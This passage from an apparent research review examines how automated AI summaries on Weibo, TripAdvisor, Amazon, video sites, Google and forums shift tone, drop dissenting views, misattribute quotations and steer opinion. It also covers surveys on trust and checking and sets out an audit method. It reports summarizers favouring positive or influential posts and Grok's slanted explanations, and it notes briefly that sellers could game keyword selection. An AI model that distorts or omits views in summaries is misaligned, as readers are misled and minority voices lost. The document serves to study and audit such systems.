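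The evidence of bias in the sampling step is weaker than the paper suggests. For each hashtag, Liu and Zhang tested whether the scores of the full set of posts differed from the median score of the picked ones. They found a significant difference for 1,939 hashtags, or 80%, and expected only 5% by chance. That 5% is much too low, because a summary used about nine posts while the average hashtag had 266. The median of nine randomly picked posts will often differ from the typical score, and a test with 266 posts is sensitive enough to detect the difference. If scores follow a bell curve, random picking would produce a significant difference for about three quarters of hashtags of average size. The share would be lower for small hashtags, so Liu and Zhang would have needed to repeat the test with random picks to learn the true chance rate. A second test, which compared the spread of scores,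 has a similar problem because nine posts can't reproduce the spread of 266.

The rise in the average from 0.39 to 0.45 is better evidence. Random picks would be too positive for some hashtags and too negative for others, and over 2,421 hashtags these errors should mostly cancel out. But some of the 644,485 posts appeared after the hashtag had stopped trending, probably too late for the summarizer to use. If late posts tend to be more negative, the summarizer could have picked fairly from the posts available and still produced a more positive set.

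The shift in the writing step is too large to be chance, with a margin of error of only 0.03 points either way. Some doubt remains because the model scored posts one at a time but scored each summary as a single, more polished text. A summary that combines several mildly positive posts might score higher than any of them. The study includes no human-written summaries for comparison, and Liu and Zhang don't report checking the scores against human readers' judgments. The summaries did reflect the general mood, though. Posts under hashtags with negative summaries were already 1.12 points more negative than posts under hashtags without a summary.

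Liu and Zhang noticed that the posts the system picked often came from influential accounts, such as verified institutions and users with many followers. They didn't test this pattern, but it could explain some of the shift in the sampling step. If Mill Street were a Weibo hashtag, the system might pick the council's cheerful announcement over a comment from the wheelchair user's daughter.

Liu and Zhang point out that the Chinese government has long promoted "positive energy" in online discussion, which may also influence how a Chinese company trains and designs its summarizer. Chinese policy can't fully explain positive summaries, however, since TripAdvisor's are also more positive than the reviews they condense.

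### Whether the summaries changed later posts

In late 2024, only some trending hashtags had a summary, so Liu and Zhang could use difference-in-differences. This method compares how much two groups change over the same period, so a difference that existed beforehand doesn't count as an effect.

> effect = change in tone for hashtags with a summary − change in tone for hashtags without one

The researchers split each hashtag's posts at the last day it trended. They compared 1,567 hashtags that had a positive summary, and separately 642 that had a negative one, with 2,728 that had none.

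Posts became 0.003 points more positive under the hashtags without a summary and 0.038 points more negative under those with a positive summary, so the estimated effect of a positive summary was −0.041 (standard error 0.041, 95% range about −0.12 to 0.04). Positive summaries evidently didn't make later posts much more positive. The estimated effect of negative summaries was 0.013 (standard error 0.059), which was also not significant. The results were similar when the researchers matched hashtags by type, popularity, length and time on the trending list.

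This seems to conflict with the laboratory experiments, in which a one-sided summary of search results shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The most likely explanation is that few people who posted on Weibo had read the summary. To see it, users had to scroll down to a collapsed box and click it, and the feature existed only in the mobile app. Weibo also turned the feature on for a hashtag only after enough users had asked for it.

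If few posters read the summary, the study could have missed a real effect on those who did. Suppose the summary shifted its readers' tone by a quarter of a standard deviation, and one poster in 20 had read it. If posts' scores have a standard deviation of about one point, the average shift among all posters would be only 0.0125 points, less than a third of the study's standard error and too small for the study to detect.

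The timing of the comparison may also have hidden an effect. Summaries typically appeared on the day a hashtag trended, but the researchers counted that day's posts as "before". If a summary influenced people within hours, the "before" posts already included some of its effect. The "after" posts came once the hashtag had left the trending list, when fewer people were probably looking at it.

The study also measured the tone of posts rather than people's beliefs. A Weibo user could read a cheerful summary, conclude that most people welcome a new policy and write an angrier post in response. Someone persuaded by the summary might not post at all. In the experiments on readers, people reported their attitudes directly, so a change in belief could appear there without appearing in Weibo posts.

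Finally, most of the laboratory summaries were deliberately one-sided, and the default history texts, which weren't, had much smaller effects. The null result on Weibo is good evidence that an inconspicuous summary didn't noticeably change the mood of a discussion, but weak evidence about a summary that everyone sees first. By May 2025, Weibo had added the summaries to its website as a tab on hashtag pages, so a repeat of the study might find something different.

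### What people write after reading a summary of reviews

In November 2023, TripAdvisor began placing automated summaries at the top of the review pages of selected hotels. In *The Effect of Review Summary*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues compared TripAdvisor reviews of 619 of these hotels with reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, which had no such summaries. They looked at the three months before and after the launch. If a hotel's service got worse, guests should have complained on both sites, so a change on TripAdvisor alone probably had another cause.

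The number of reviews per month on TripAdvisor fell by 18% relative to Expedia. The average rating rose by 0.056 points on a 5-point scale. Reviews also became about 4% shorter, although this result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The changes were largest for lower-class hotels.

| Hotels | Number of reviews | Share of reviews that were strongly negative |
|---|---|---|
| All | −18% | −1.2 percentage points |
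| Below four stars | −22% | −2.1 percentage points |
| Four stars or more | −12% | −0.4 percentage points (not significant) |

These figures don't support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the decline came mainly from strongly negative reviews. Suppose 15 of every 100 reviews were strongly negative before the launch. Afterward there would be 82 reviews, of which 13.8%, or about 11, would be strongly negative. Only about four of the 18 missing reviews would therefore have been strongly negative, and the other 14 would have been milder.

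The missing complaints still matter, because they were concentrated at hotels where a traveler may most need a warning. TripAdvisor's summaries draw on recent reviews, so a shortage of complaints could also make the next summary more positive. The laboratory experiments didn't test this kind of feedback loop, and the TripAdvisor study provides field evidence for one part of it.

Reviews also became more like the summaries in topic, tone and length, though topic similarity rose by only 0.007 on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers think inexperienced reviewers were imitating the summary, because the change was statistically significant only for them. But the estimates for the two groups were nearly the same, at 0.006 for inexperienced reviewers and 0.005 for experienced ones. The comparison with Expedia also can't rule out that TripAdvisor changed something else that winter, such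 as how it asked guests for reviews.

On Amazon, Sun and Tong's *Amplifying or Muting?* (2026) found the opposite effect on the number of reviews. They compared similar women's sweaters with and without summaries. The summaries led to more reviews later but no significant change in ratings. The increase was larger for sweaters whose reviews contained controversial information.

Sales could explain part of the conflict. Earlier research cited in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) found that summaries increased purchases. If a summary persuades more people to buy a sweater, more people can review it, even if each buyer is no more likely to do so. A count of reviews can't separate a change in the number of buyers from a change in how likely each one is to write a review, so researchers would also need to know how many buyers or guests each product or hotel had.

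Studies also disagree about whether later reviews become more alike. *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of two large Chinese travel sites, found that reviewers tried to add what the summary lacked. When a site summarized only the text of reviews, a larger share of new reviews included photos, and text-only reviews became more novel. When a site also summarized photos, the share of reviews with photos fell, but the photos people added became more novel.

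This could be consistent with the TripAdvisor results. A guest can write about the same topics as the summary, such as breakfast and location, and still say something new about them. Such a review would score as more similar on a measure of topics but might score as less similar on a measure of novelty. Findings from earlier studies of shopping sites differ in the same way. Liu and Zhang report that Alavi and Nozari found a narrower range of topics in Amazon reviews after summaries appeared, and that Su and colleagues found richer reviews.

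### Comments on videos and Reddit

Bilibili, a Chinese video site, shows viewers' comments moving across the screen at the moment in the video they respond to. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Time-Synchronized AI-Generated Video Summaries*, Pan, Wang and Li (2026) studied summaries that appear in step with the video. The summaries led viewers to write more comments, but the comments became more alike, which the researchers attribute partly to anchoring. This similarity is consistent with the laboratory finding by Heseltine and colleagues that comments were closer to the summary.

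Comments increased here, whereas engagement was lower in those simulations. One reason may be that people can read a summary of a thread instead of the comments they would have answered, while a summary beside a video can help them follow the video and find something to say.

*The multi-dimensional impact of AI-generated summaries on user behavior* (2026) reports a field experiment on a leading Chinese video platform. The abstract doesn't name the platform, so it may be the same one discussed above. Summaries increased likes and comments, but people started fewer new threads and wrote more replies to existing ones, a shift that the total number of comments doesn't show. The conversation may be livelier as a result, but people may also be raising fewer points.

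People can also read a summary instead of watching the video it describes. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* reports a randomized experiment that compared factual summaries with ones that withheld key details to create suspense. Factual summaries reduced views of science videos and of history and humanities videos. Suspenseful summaries also reduced views of science videos, whose viewers wanted information, but increased views of history and humanities videos. A platform that judges its summaries by video views would therefore have a reason to make some of them less informative.

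A summary can also affect a discussion on a different site. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) examines how Google's AI Overviews affected Reddit. Google lets the overviews cite Reddit's ordinary communities but not those marked "not safe for work", although both kinds appear in normal search results. The researchers used the excluded communities as a comparison group and followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025.

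After Google expanded AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the ordinary communities rose 12.0% and the number of people commenting rose 12.4%, both relative to the excluded communities. Small and mid-sized communities gained the most in relative terms. A discussion site can therefore gain participants from AI Overviews, even though publishers have lost clicks to them.

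The effect on comments was 2.3 times larger in communities mainly about experience, such as opinions and personal advice, than in those mainly about facts. A model sorted the communities into these two groups. Zhang and colleagues argue that a short answer can satisfy someone who wants a fact but makes someone who wants other people's experiences more likely to visit. For example, a reader who learns from an overview when Mill Street closes to cars may still want to read what it is like to live there.

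This advantage shrank after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions on the search page. Experience-based communities lost their extra gain in comments, and their extra gain in commenters fell by 59%. If a search engine can also answer follow-up questions, fewer people need to go to the discussion.

The comparison group is the study's main weakness. Communities with adult content differ from the rest of Reddit in many ways, and any other change that sent people from Google to only the ordinary communities would look like an effect of the overviews. AI Overviews had also been available to American users since May 2024, so the "before" period wasn't free of them.

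The field studies suggest that a summary's effect depends on what it replaces. On TripAdvisor, the summary appeared where guests were about to write and may have made another review seem unnecessary. On Google, summaries introduced people to discussions they might not have found. This explanation doesn't account for every result, and most of the studies cover a single platform, so a summary's effect on a new site is hard to predict.

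### Reviews that are easier to pick up

If a summarizer favors certain kinds of writing, people who want influence have a reason to write that way. The closest thing to a documented case involves fake reviews on Amazon, where some sellers recruit people through social media groups to buy a product, write a five-star review and receive a refund.

Zhai and Ching argue that Amazon's summarizer gives paid reviews too much weight. The software finds the keywords that reviews mention most often, then judges the tone of only the reviews that contain them, and a small language model writes the summary paragraph. Paid reviewers often know little about the product, so they tend to write long, general praise that repeats common themes. A buyer who describes an unusual defect may mention none of the keywords, in which case the software leaves that review out.

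The researchers couldn't see which reviews Amazon's system had used, so they counted common themes in reviews that earlier studies had identified as fake or authentic. The fake reviews contained more of these themes. They also found that products likely to have fake reviews received more positive summaries than other products with similar average ratings.

Sales seem to have shifted toward products with less credible reviews after Amazon introduced the summaries. Products with low grades on RateBud, a site that assesses the credibility of reviews, improved their sales ranks by an average of 20%. Products that Amazon sells itself, which rarely have fake reviews, dropped in rank by about 10%. These results are preliminary, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as price and advertising.

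None of this shows that anyone wrote for the summarizer. Researchers had noticed that fake reviews resemble each other long before Amazon launched its summaries in August 2023, so sellers probably benefited by accident. There seems to be no well-documented case of forum users writing comments for a summarizer to pick up. But a seller who understands the keyword step could easily tell paid reviewers which words to use.

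### Summaries on forums

Forums have had automated summaries for several years, but most of the evidence about them comes from the forums' own notices and users' complaints. One of the better-documented examples is the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The site's staff use an account called SummaryBot to comment under posts with a one-sentence "executive summary" and a list of key points.

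The summaries usually make clear whose views they contain. In a set of ten from 2026, eight had the phrase "the author argues" in the opening sentence. Several also kept qualifiers such as "tentative" and "speculative". Such wording can't show that the summaries were faithful, but it makes readers less likely to mistake one person's opinion for an established fact.

Each comment ends with a notice in which the EA Forum Team states that the comment was auto-generated and invites readers to "point out issues with this summary by replying to the comment". A correction would appear directly below the error, where later readers can see it, unlike a complaint that goes only to Google or Apple. This depends on someone noticing the error and replying. Nobody has published a count of how often readers have replied with corrections, or of how often the staff then changed a summary.

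The people behind an earlier project on the same forum were more open about its faults. By August 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Weekly summaries project*, Zoe Williams was publishing weekly digests of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related site about reasoning and AI. After she stopped, a user named Hamish automated the job with GPT-4 for about $5, as he and his collaborators explain in *GPT-powered EA/LW weekly summary*, posted in August 2023.

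Their software picked posts from the past week that had scored more than 50 in readers' votes. The makers soon realized that this penalized recent posts, which had had less time to collect votes, and planned to wait a week before choosing. To fit long posts within the model's limit, they at first cut out the middle. If a writer raised the main objection to her own argument halfway through, the model never received it, so even a better model would have left it out of the summary.

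*GPT-powered EA/LW weekly summary* came with a warning from its makers that the summaries often dropped valuable details or got the emphasis wrong. They hadn't found any invented claims, but they had done little checking. Within days, readers replied that the digest named only one author for several posts that had more than one. One reader also asked for a prominent warning at the top about accuracy, emphasis and the missing middle sections. The software that collected the posts caused the author error, so a test of GPT-4's summaries alone would not have revealed it.

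Users of Boing Boing's forum, which runs on Discourse's software, were less welcoming when summaries appeared there. In *Q&A on Non-Moderation Matters (Mechanics, How-To, etc.)*, one user complained that the summarizer had poor reading comprehension and attributed quotations to the people quoting them. This mistake is easy to make on a forum, where people often quote part of a comment to answer it. On Mill Street, a supporter of the plan might quote the pharmacist's objection before replying to it, and a summary could then count the supporter as an opponent.

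Another user wanted a way to make the software try again after an error. The user suggested that an ordinary account post the summaries and revise them in response to replies, but recognized that people might learn to manipulate it. A third asked what would happen if a summary broke the forum's rules. Moderators can warn or ban a person who keeps misquoting others, but warning or banning a summary button makes little sense.

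These complaints reveal real weaknesses, but they aren't a reliable measure of how common the errors are. The people who complained may have disliked AI features in general, and satisfied readers had little reason to post. The laboratory tests of faithfulness didn't use comment threads, so there is still no good estimate of how often forum summaries attribute a view to the wrong person.

### How a small bias could grow in a network

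Most field studies follow one site for a few months. A slight bias could matter more if it spreads as people influenced by one post write posts of their own. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, models this process mathematically. The model covers posts edited by AI rather than summaries, and its results for networks come from simulations.

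The researchers first asked nine language models to improve human-written posts on contested topics while preserving their voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in a consistent direction on most topics, for example toward gun control and against atheism.

The researchers then modeled a network in which everyone has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor). At each step, people combine their original opinion with what they see from others:

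> new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of others' opinions after AI editing

The number λ stands for stubbornness. A person with a λ of 0.9 hardly listens to anyone, while a person with a λ of 0.1 mostly follows others. In the simplest version, AI editing pulls every opinion part of the way toward a fixed point:

> edited opinion = m × opinion + (1 − m) × fixed point

If the average opinion is 0.50, the fixed point is 0.70 and m is 0.9, one round of editing raises the average to 0.52. But readers who see the edited posts move slightly toward them, and their next posts start from a higher point before AI edits them again. Stubbornness limits the rise by pulling people back to where they began. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the final shift is

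> final shift = one round's shift × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

The table applies this formula to the example.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Shift from one round of editing | Final shift in average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.038 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.0125 |

The bias grows almost fivefold among people who are easily influenced but shrinks among stubborn ones. Whether the bias compounds therefore depends heavily on how easily people are influenced, which is difficult to measure.

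The researchers also ran simulations on part of Twitter's real network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections. They used the editing bias they had measured in one model, Gemma 3 12B, and assumed that 60% of users let it edit their posts. For abortion, the final shift in the most extreme case was 8.9 times the bias from a single round, though a large ratio can result when the initial bias is very small.

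A summary could have a weaker effect than an edited post because it leaves the original posts unchanged, so people can still read what others wrote. It could also have a stronger effect because it can reach everyone who opens a discussion, while an edited post reaches only its writer's audience. In the model, the effect compounds only if people move toward the opinions they see, and Liu and Zhang found no sign of this in the tone of Weibo posts.

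Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested X's "Explain this post" button, which is closer to a summarizer and has Grok add context to a user's post. Following X's published instructions for the feature, they had Grok explain 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed abortion, five times each. This produced 1,170 claims, and a model labeled the stance of each.

Grok's claims agreed with the posts against abortion more often than with the posts for abortion rights, by an estimated 24 percentage points. With only 78 posts, the estimate was imprecise, with a range of 9 to 38 points. The researchers then removed X's instructions to Grok one at a time. When they removed the instruction to give insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant.

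## Surveys and click records on use, trust and checking

The harm a misleading summary does depends on how many people read it, and may also depend on how many check it. Researchers can survey people about both or, with permission, record what they do in their browsers. The two methods give similar estimates of how many people come across summaries but very different estimates of how many check them.

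### How many people meet summaries

In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure was 16% among those under 35. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports that use did not rise in the UK or the US.

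Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 34% of users, or about 3% of all respondents, had chatbots summarize news, while 42% of users asked follow-up questions. Only 1% of respondents called chatbots their main source of news.

Search engines show summaries without being asked, so these summaries reach far more people. In August 2025, 65% of American adults said they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and another 13% weren't sure how often they did, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* (2025). Six months later, 60% said they ever read them, according to Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*. The share was 72% among adults under 30 and 38% among those 65 and over.

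Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports a similar figure. In March 2025, 58% of 900 American adults who let Pew track their browsing made at least one Google search that produced a summary.

People's memories of what they saw are less reliable than this agreement suggests. In the six-country survey in Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), an average of 54% said they had seen a generated search answer in the past week. In France, 29% said so, although Google had not launched AI Overviews there. Some of them may have used another search engine, but others probably mistook an ordinary extract for an AI answer. Xu and colleagues point out that users may also make the opposite mistake and not realize that AI wrote an overview.

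The share of searches that produce a summary depends on what people search for. Pew found summaries on 18% of its panel's searches in March 2025, but on 60% of those that began with a question word. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found them on about 42% of searches by Americans using Chrome on a computer in early 2026. Xu and colleagues found a much lower rate that spring because they studied trending searches, few of which are questions.

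### Trust and blame

About half the people who see search summaries trust them, but few trust them a lot. In Pew's August 2025 survey, 53% of those who had seen them had at least some trust in the information, and 6% trusted it a lot. Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers. Only a fifth of those who had seen the summaries found them very or extremely useful. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, 50% of those who had seen AI answers trusted them.

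The Digital News Report 2026 put trust in chatbots for news at 20% overall, 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't. The gap doesn't show that using a chatbot builds trust, because people who distrust chatbots have less reason to use one.

*Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (BBC and Ipsos, 2025) found that just over a third of UK adults, and half of those under 35, trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. Ipsos, a polling company, surveyed 2,000 people in May 2025. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, ran a survey from November 2025 to March 2026 and found that 74% worried that information from AI might be inaccurate. The surveys' questions differ too much to show a trend, and a person can worry about errors in general but still trust a particular summary.

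The BBC survey asked about responsibility in three ways and got three different pictures.

| Question | AI companies | Others | News providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should ensure that AI answers are accurate? | 36% | Government or regulators, 31% | 23% |
| Who is to blame for an error? | 18% | The AI technology itself, 20% | 13% |
| Should the news source be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news? | – | – | 35% agreed |

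The report emphasizes the 35%, which comes from a test of people's quick reactions to a statement. People can agree with a statement about news sources more easily than they can single them out for blame, so the 13% is probably a better guide to how often readers would blame a publisher first. The BBC also has an interest in showing that other companies' errors damage its reputation. But even 13% harms a publisher that didn't write the sentence and often can't correct it.

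Ipsos also held workshops with 36 people, who tended to blame the AI tool for small errors such as a wrong date. When an error changed the meaning of a story, they put more of the blame on the news outlet named in the summary. If this holds more widely, serious errors do publishers the most harm.

### Knowing about errors and asking anyway

In the BBC survey, 84% said a factual error would have a major impact on their trust in a summary. Ipsos tested this by showing all participants a summary with an error and warning half of them that journalists had found one. The share who quickly rejected the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" was 11 percentage points higher after the warning. And 45% said they would be less likely to ask AI about the news in future.

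Interviews with regular users suggest that such intentions may not last. In October 2025 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research group, interviewed 53 people in the US and India who used chatbots at least once a week. The interviewees shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization* reports that many mentioned inaccurate or outdated answers, but none had stopped using chatbots because of them.

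Researchers at Northwestern University heard much the same from 20 people who used AI to find news. All of them preferred it to going directly to a publisher. "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect," researcher Nick Hagar said in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), but they thought the convenience was worth it for most purposes. They still turned to established news outlets for important stories.

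Both groups included only people who were still using AI, so these studies can't show how many people quit because of errors. They do show that people can know about errors and keep using AI, and a larger survey by Pew Research Center supports this. About half of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, and only 24% find it easy to tell what is true.

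Participants in both studies often relied on the presence of a source instead of opening it. Some Northwestern participants described trust as a "transitive property". They trusted CNN, so they trusted an answer that cited CNN. CNTI's interviewees likewise assumed that answers matched the linked pages and rarely clicked. Audits have often found links that don't support the claims they accompany. Such links can therefore make readers more confident in a summary without giving them more reason to trust it.

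### Clicks with and without a summary

Pew's browsing records show that people rarely follow the links in search summaries. Its researchers examined 68,879 different Google searches from March 2025 and identified the next page each person visited. People clicked a search result after 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary after only 1% of visits to pages with one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

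In Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*, Google said Pew's study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that did not represent its traffic. One of the two more specific objections the article adds is that Pew's sample is a tiny fraction of Google's roughly 500 billion monthly searches. This objection is weak because a sample's precision depends mainly on how many people and searches it contains, not on its share of all searches.

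The stronger objection is that Pew repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, but Google's results change from week to week. Some pages that Pew counted as having a summary probably had none when the person saw them, and some that it counted as having none probably had one. If these mistakes were random, they would make the two groups look more alike, so the true gap would be larger than Pew measured. But Pew may also have missed clicks on links that had disappeared by April, and it counted only the first three sources in each summary, so the 1% could be too low.

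A more basic problem is that summaries appear more often on certain kinds of searches. Someone who asks when the next full moon is doesn't need to open another page, with or without a summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the records, adjusting for differences between people and for the length and form of each query. In their model's baseline case, the odds of a click were about half as high with a summary as without one, close to the ratio in the raw figures. The gap was smaller for longer queries. The researchers do not claim that the summaries caused the gap, because their data came from ordinary browsing rather than an experiment.

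In an experiment in January and February 2026, Agarwal and Sen had 1,065 Americans install a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing for up to two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. In both this group and the group that saw Google as usual, more than 95% of participants noticed no change or weren't sure. A third group, sent to Google's conversational AI Mode, had too many dropouts for a fair comparison.

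| Searches | Clicks per search: summaries on | Summaries hidden | Searches with no click: summaries on | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 | 50% | 47% |

Summaries therefore reduced clicks to other sites by about 38% when they appeared. The second row, which covers searches with no summary for the extension to hide, is a check on the method. The two groups behaved almost alike on those searches. A June 2026 revision of the paper put the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

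This is much stronger evidence than Pew's, and it supports the same conclusion. The overall click rates are higher than Pew's, probably because the extension recorded clicks directly instead of inferring them from the next page. The participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and the experiment didn't cover phones. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, but the searches for which Google puts summaries there may also differ in other ways.

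Google's main reply came before the experiment. In August 2025 Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that Google's total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year. She added that people were searching more and that slightly more of their clicks were "quality clicks", after which they didn't quickly go back to Google. She gave no figures.

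The total number of clicks can stay stable while clicks per search fall, if people search more. But Agarwal and Sen found that summaries didn't change how often people searched, at least within two weeks. They also found no difference in how quickly people left the sites they opened or how long they stayed, which is evidence against the claim about quality.

### What people say about clicking

People report far more clicking than the records show. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links in them, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. Even if "always or often" meant only one answer in four and "sometimes" one in twenty, people would click a cited source after about 10% of answers, ten times the rate Pew recorded.

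Pew probably missed some clicks, but not enough to explain the gap. In Agarwal and Sen's data, links inside summaries produced about 8% of all clicks. If that 8% is a share of clicks on pages with a summary, it comes to about three clicks per hundred searches. Survey respondents may remember the times they clicked better than the times they didn't, or give the answer that sounds responsible. The BBC survey found a similar gap between two statements of intention. In that survey, 64% quickly agreed that it was important to watch for errors in AI content, but only 38% agreed that they would question the information in an AI summary.

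In the Digital News Report 2026, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. In the 27 markets where the question was asked, only 9% used chatbots for news, so the figure among users is about four in nine. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* makes the 4% look like a share of users by setting it beside the 44% of users who trust AI news. There is no comparable browsing record to test what users reported, and the search data suggest that four in nine is too high.

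Clicking is also an imperfect measure of checking. Of the chatbot users who clicked through, 51% said they wanted more detail, though they were more likely than search or social media users to say they wanted to verify the news. People can also check without clicking a source, as some of CNTI's interviewees did by asking a second chatbot the same question. This may expose an invented fact but is less likely to reveal an omission, because different companies' models tend to keep and drop similar information.

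### Readers of forum threads

People who study discussions for a living may be more careful. For *Disentangling Threads* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues interviewed 21 people with experience analyzing interviews and other texts. The participants first explored a Reddit thread of about 320 comments on improving American schools, then looked at a mock-up of a tool that sorted the comments by topic, purpose and type of reasoning and offered optional AI summaries.

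The participants liked the sorting but worried about what a summary would exclude. One feared it might "lose some of the fine details that make the difference". They wanted any summary to appear beside the original comments, not replace them. As an alternative, they suggested highlighting the relevant passages in each comment. Highlights would also steer readers' attention, but readers could still see the rest of the comment.

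These findings are about expectations, because the researchers labeled the comments themselves and asked participants to imagine that a model had done it. Most participants were under 25 and came from one university. The participants' training may explain why they thought about omissions. CNTI's interviewees seldom had reason to do so when an answer looked complete.

### Why omissions escape checking

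CNTI found that people who verified an answer usually did so because it contradicted what they already believed or because a lot depended on it. A false statement can prompt a check for the first reason. If a summary of the Mill Street thread claimed that the café lost money during the trial, a regular customer who remembered long lines might open the comments and find the mistake, in which case the error would do that reader little harm.

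Because Summary A leaves out the objection about the pharmacy, that customer sees nothing in it to doubt and nothing that contradicts what she believes. She might still find the objection if she opened the comments for another reason. Someone who drives a disabled parent to the pharmacy has more at stake and might read the whole thread, but most readers don't.

Checking therefore removes some of the harm from false claims but much less of the harm from omissions. An audit that counts only unsupported claims misses omissions, which readers are less likely to catch. Even false claims would often have gone unchecked in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, where 72% of searches with a summary ended without a visit to any outside site from the results page.

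The click records also make the experiment on one-sided search summaries look more realistic. Its participants couldn't open the results, but people seldom open a source even when they can.

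## How a summarizer in use can be tested and corrected

Because readers seldom check summaries, finding the faults falls mostly to the company that runs the summarizer (the operator) or to outside auditors.

### The steps of an audit

The following test would work for a forum or a news site.

| Step | Data needed | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the inputs | Every text available when the software ran, the texts it picked, the summary, the time, the model and its instructions | The operator. Outsiders can save only what the site displays |
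| 2. Compare the picked texts with all texts | A list of the picked texts, and the viewpoint, length and votes of every text | The operator, unless the summary links to everything it used |
| 3. Check the claims | The summaries and the exact texts behind them | Anyone who saved the public pages in time |
| 4. Measure coverage by viewpoint | The full thread, with comments sorted by viewpoint | Anyone, for a public thread, but people have to do the sorting |
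| 5. Compare tone | The same texts, with labels for who feels what about whom | Anyone, as in step 4 |
| 6. Ask contributors | Answers from a random sample of the people who wrote the texts | The operator has the contact details |

The source page has to be saved when the software writes the summary. Threads gain replies and news pages change, so an auditor who saves the page a day later may mark a correct summary as false. An operator can log everything automatically. An outsider can run a script that saves the page every few minutes, but it won't capture comments that moderators had already deleted or the instructions given to the model.

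Step 2 needs a comparison with random picks. Suppose the Mill Street plan attracts 400 comments, 100 of them against it, and the software picks 20 to summarize. Random picks would include five opposing comments on average, but two or fewer about 9% of the time. A single thread where the software picked only two therefore proves little, but the same shortfall across 50 threads would be very hard to explain by chance. The selection may still have a good reason, such as removing duplicates, so the operator should write down beforehand what the software is supposed to favor.

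For step 4, two people should list the viewpoints before they see the summary, or they may overlook the ones it omits. They can then record how many commenters hold each view, whether the summary mentions it, and whether it gives the commenters' reason. For step 5, it helps if a person also summarizes some of the same texts carefully. If the tone labels change just as often in the human summaries, the software may not be the cause.

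Contributors can spot errors that nobody else can, because they know what they meant. An auditor could ask the pharmacist, for example, whether the summary includes his view and states it correctly. The sample should include people whose comments the software never picked. For DeliberationBank, researchers collected ratings of this kind from thousands of people, partly because model judges agree only weakly with human ones, as *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* explains. However, people who feel misrepresented are probably more likely to reply, and contributors may want more space than they deserve, so their answers are best read alongside the counts from step 4.

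Measuring a summary's effect on readers requires even more cooperation. Before launching an AI search feature in 2024, The Washington Post randomly showed some readers a generated answer above its usual search results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzes data on 37,561 readers, 10,922 of them in the group with AI answers. Only the publisher could have run this test on its own site, and the researchers had to rely on its statement that it assigned readers without regard to their characteristics. The groups differed slightly before the first search, by more than chance would explain, but adjusting for this barely changed the results. An operator that wants outsiders to believe its audit could let them choose the sample and keep a copy of the logs.

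### How many claims to check

To estimate an error rate, an auditor can use the standard formula for a sample from a large population:

> n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here n is the number of claims to check, p is the expected error rate, e is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an error rate near 2% and a margin of one percentage point, the result is

> n = 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 753

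The auditor would expect to find about 15 errors among these 753 claims. A margin of half a percentage point would require about 3,000 claims. If the error rate turned out to be 10%, the margin from 753 claims would be about two points instead of one.

The formula assumes that each claim is independent of the others, but claims from the same summary usually aren't. If the software confuses the pharmacist with another commenter, it may get every claim about him wrong. If it summarized an error page instead of the article, the whole summary may be wrong. Ten claims from one summary therefore tell an auditor less than ten claims from ten summaries. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by

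> 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

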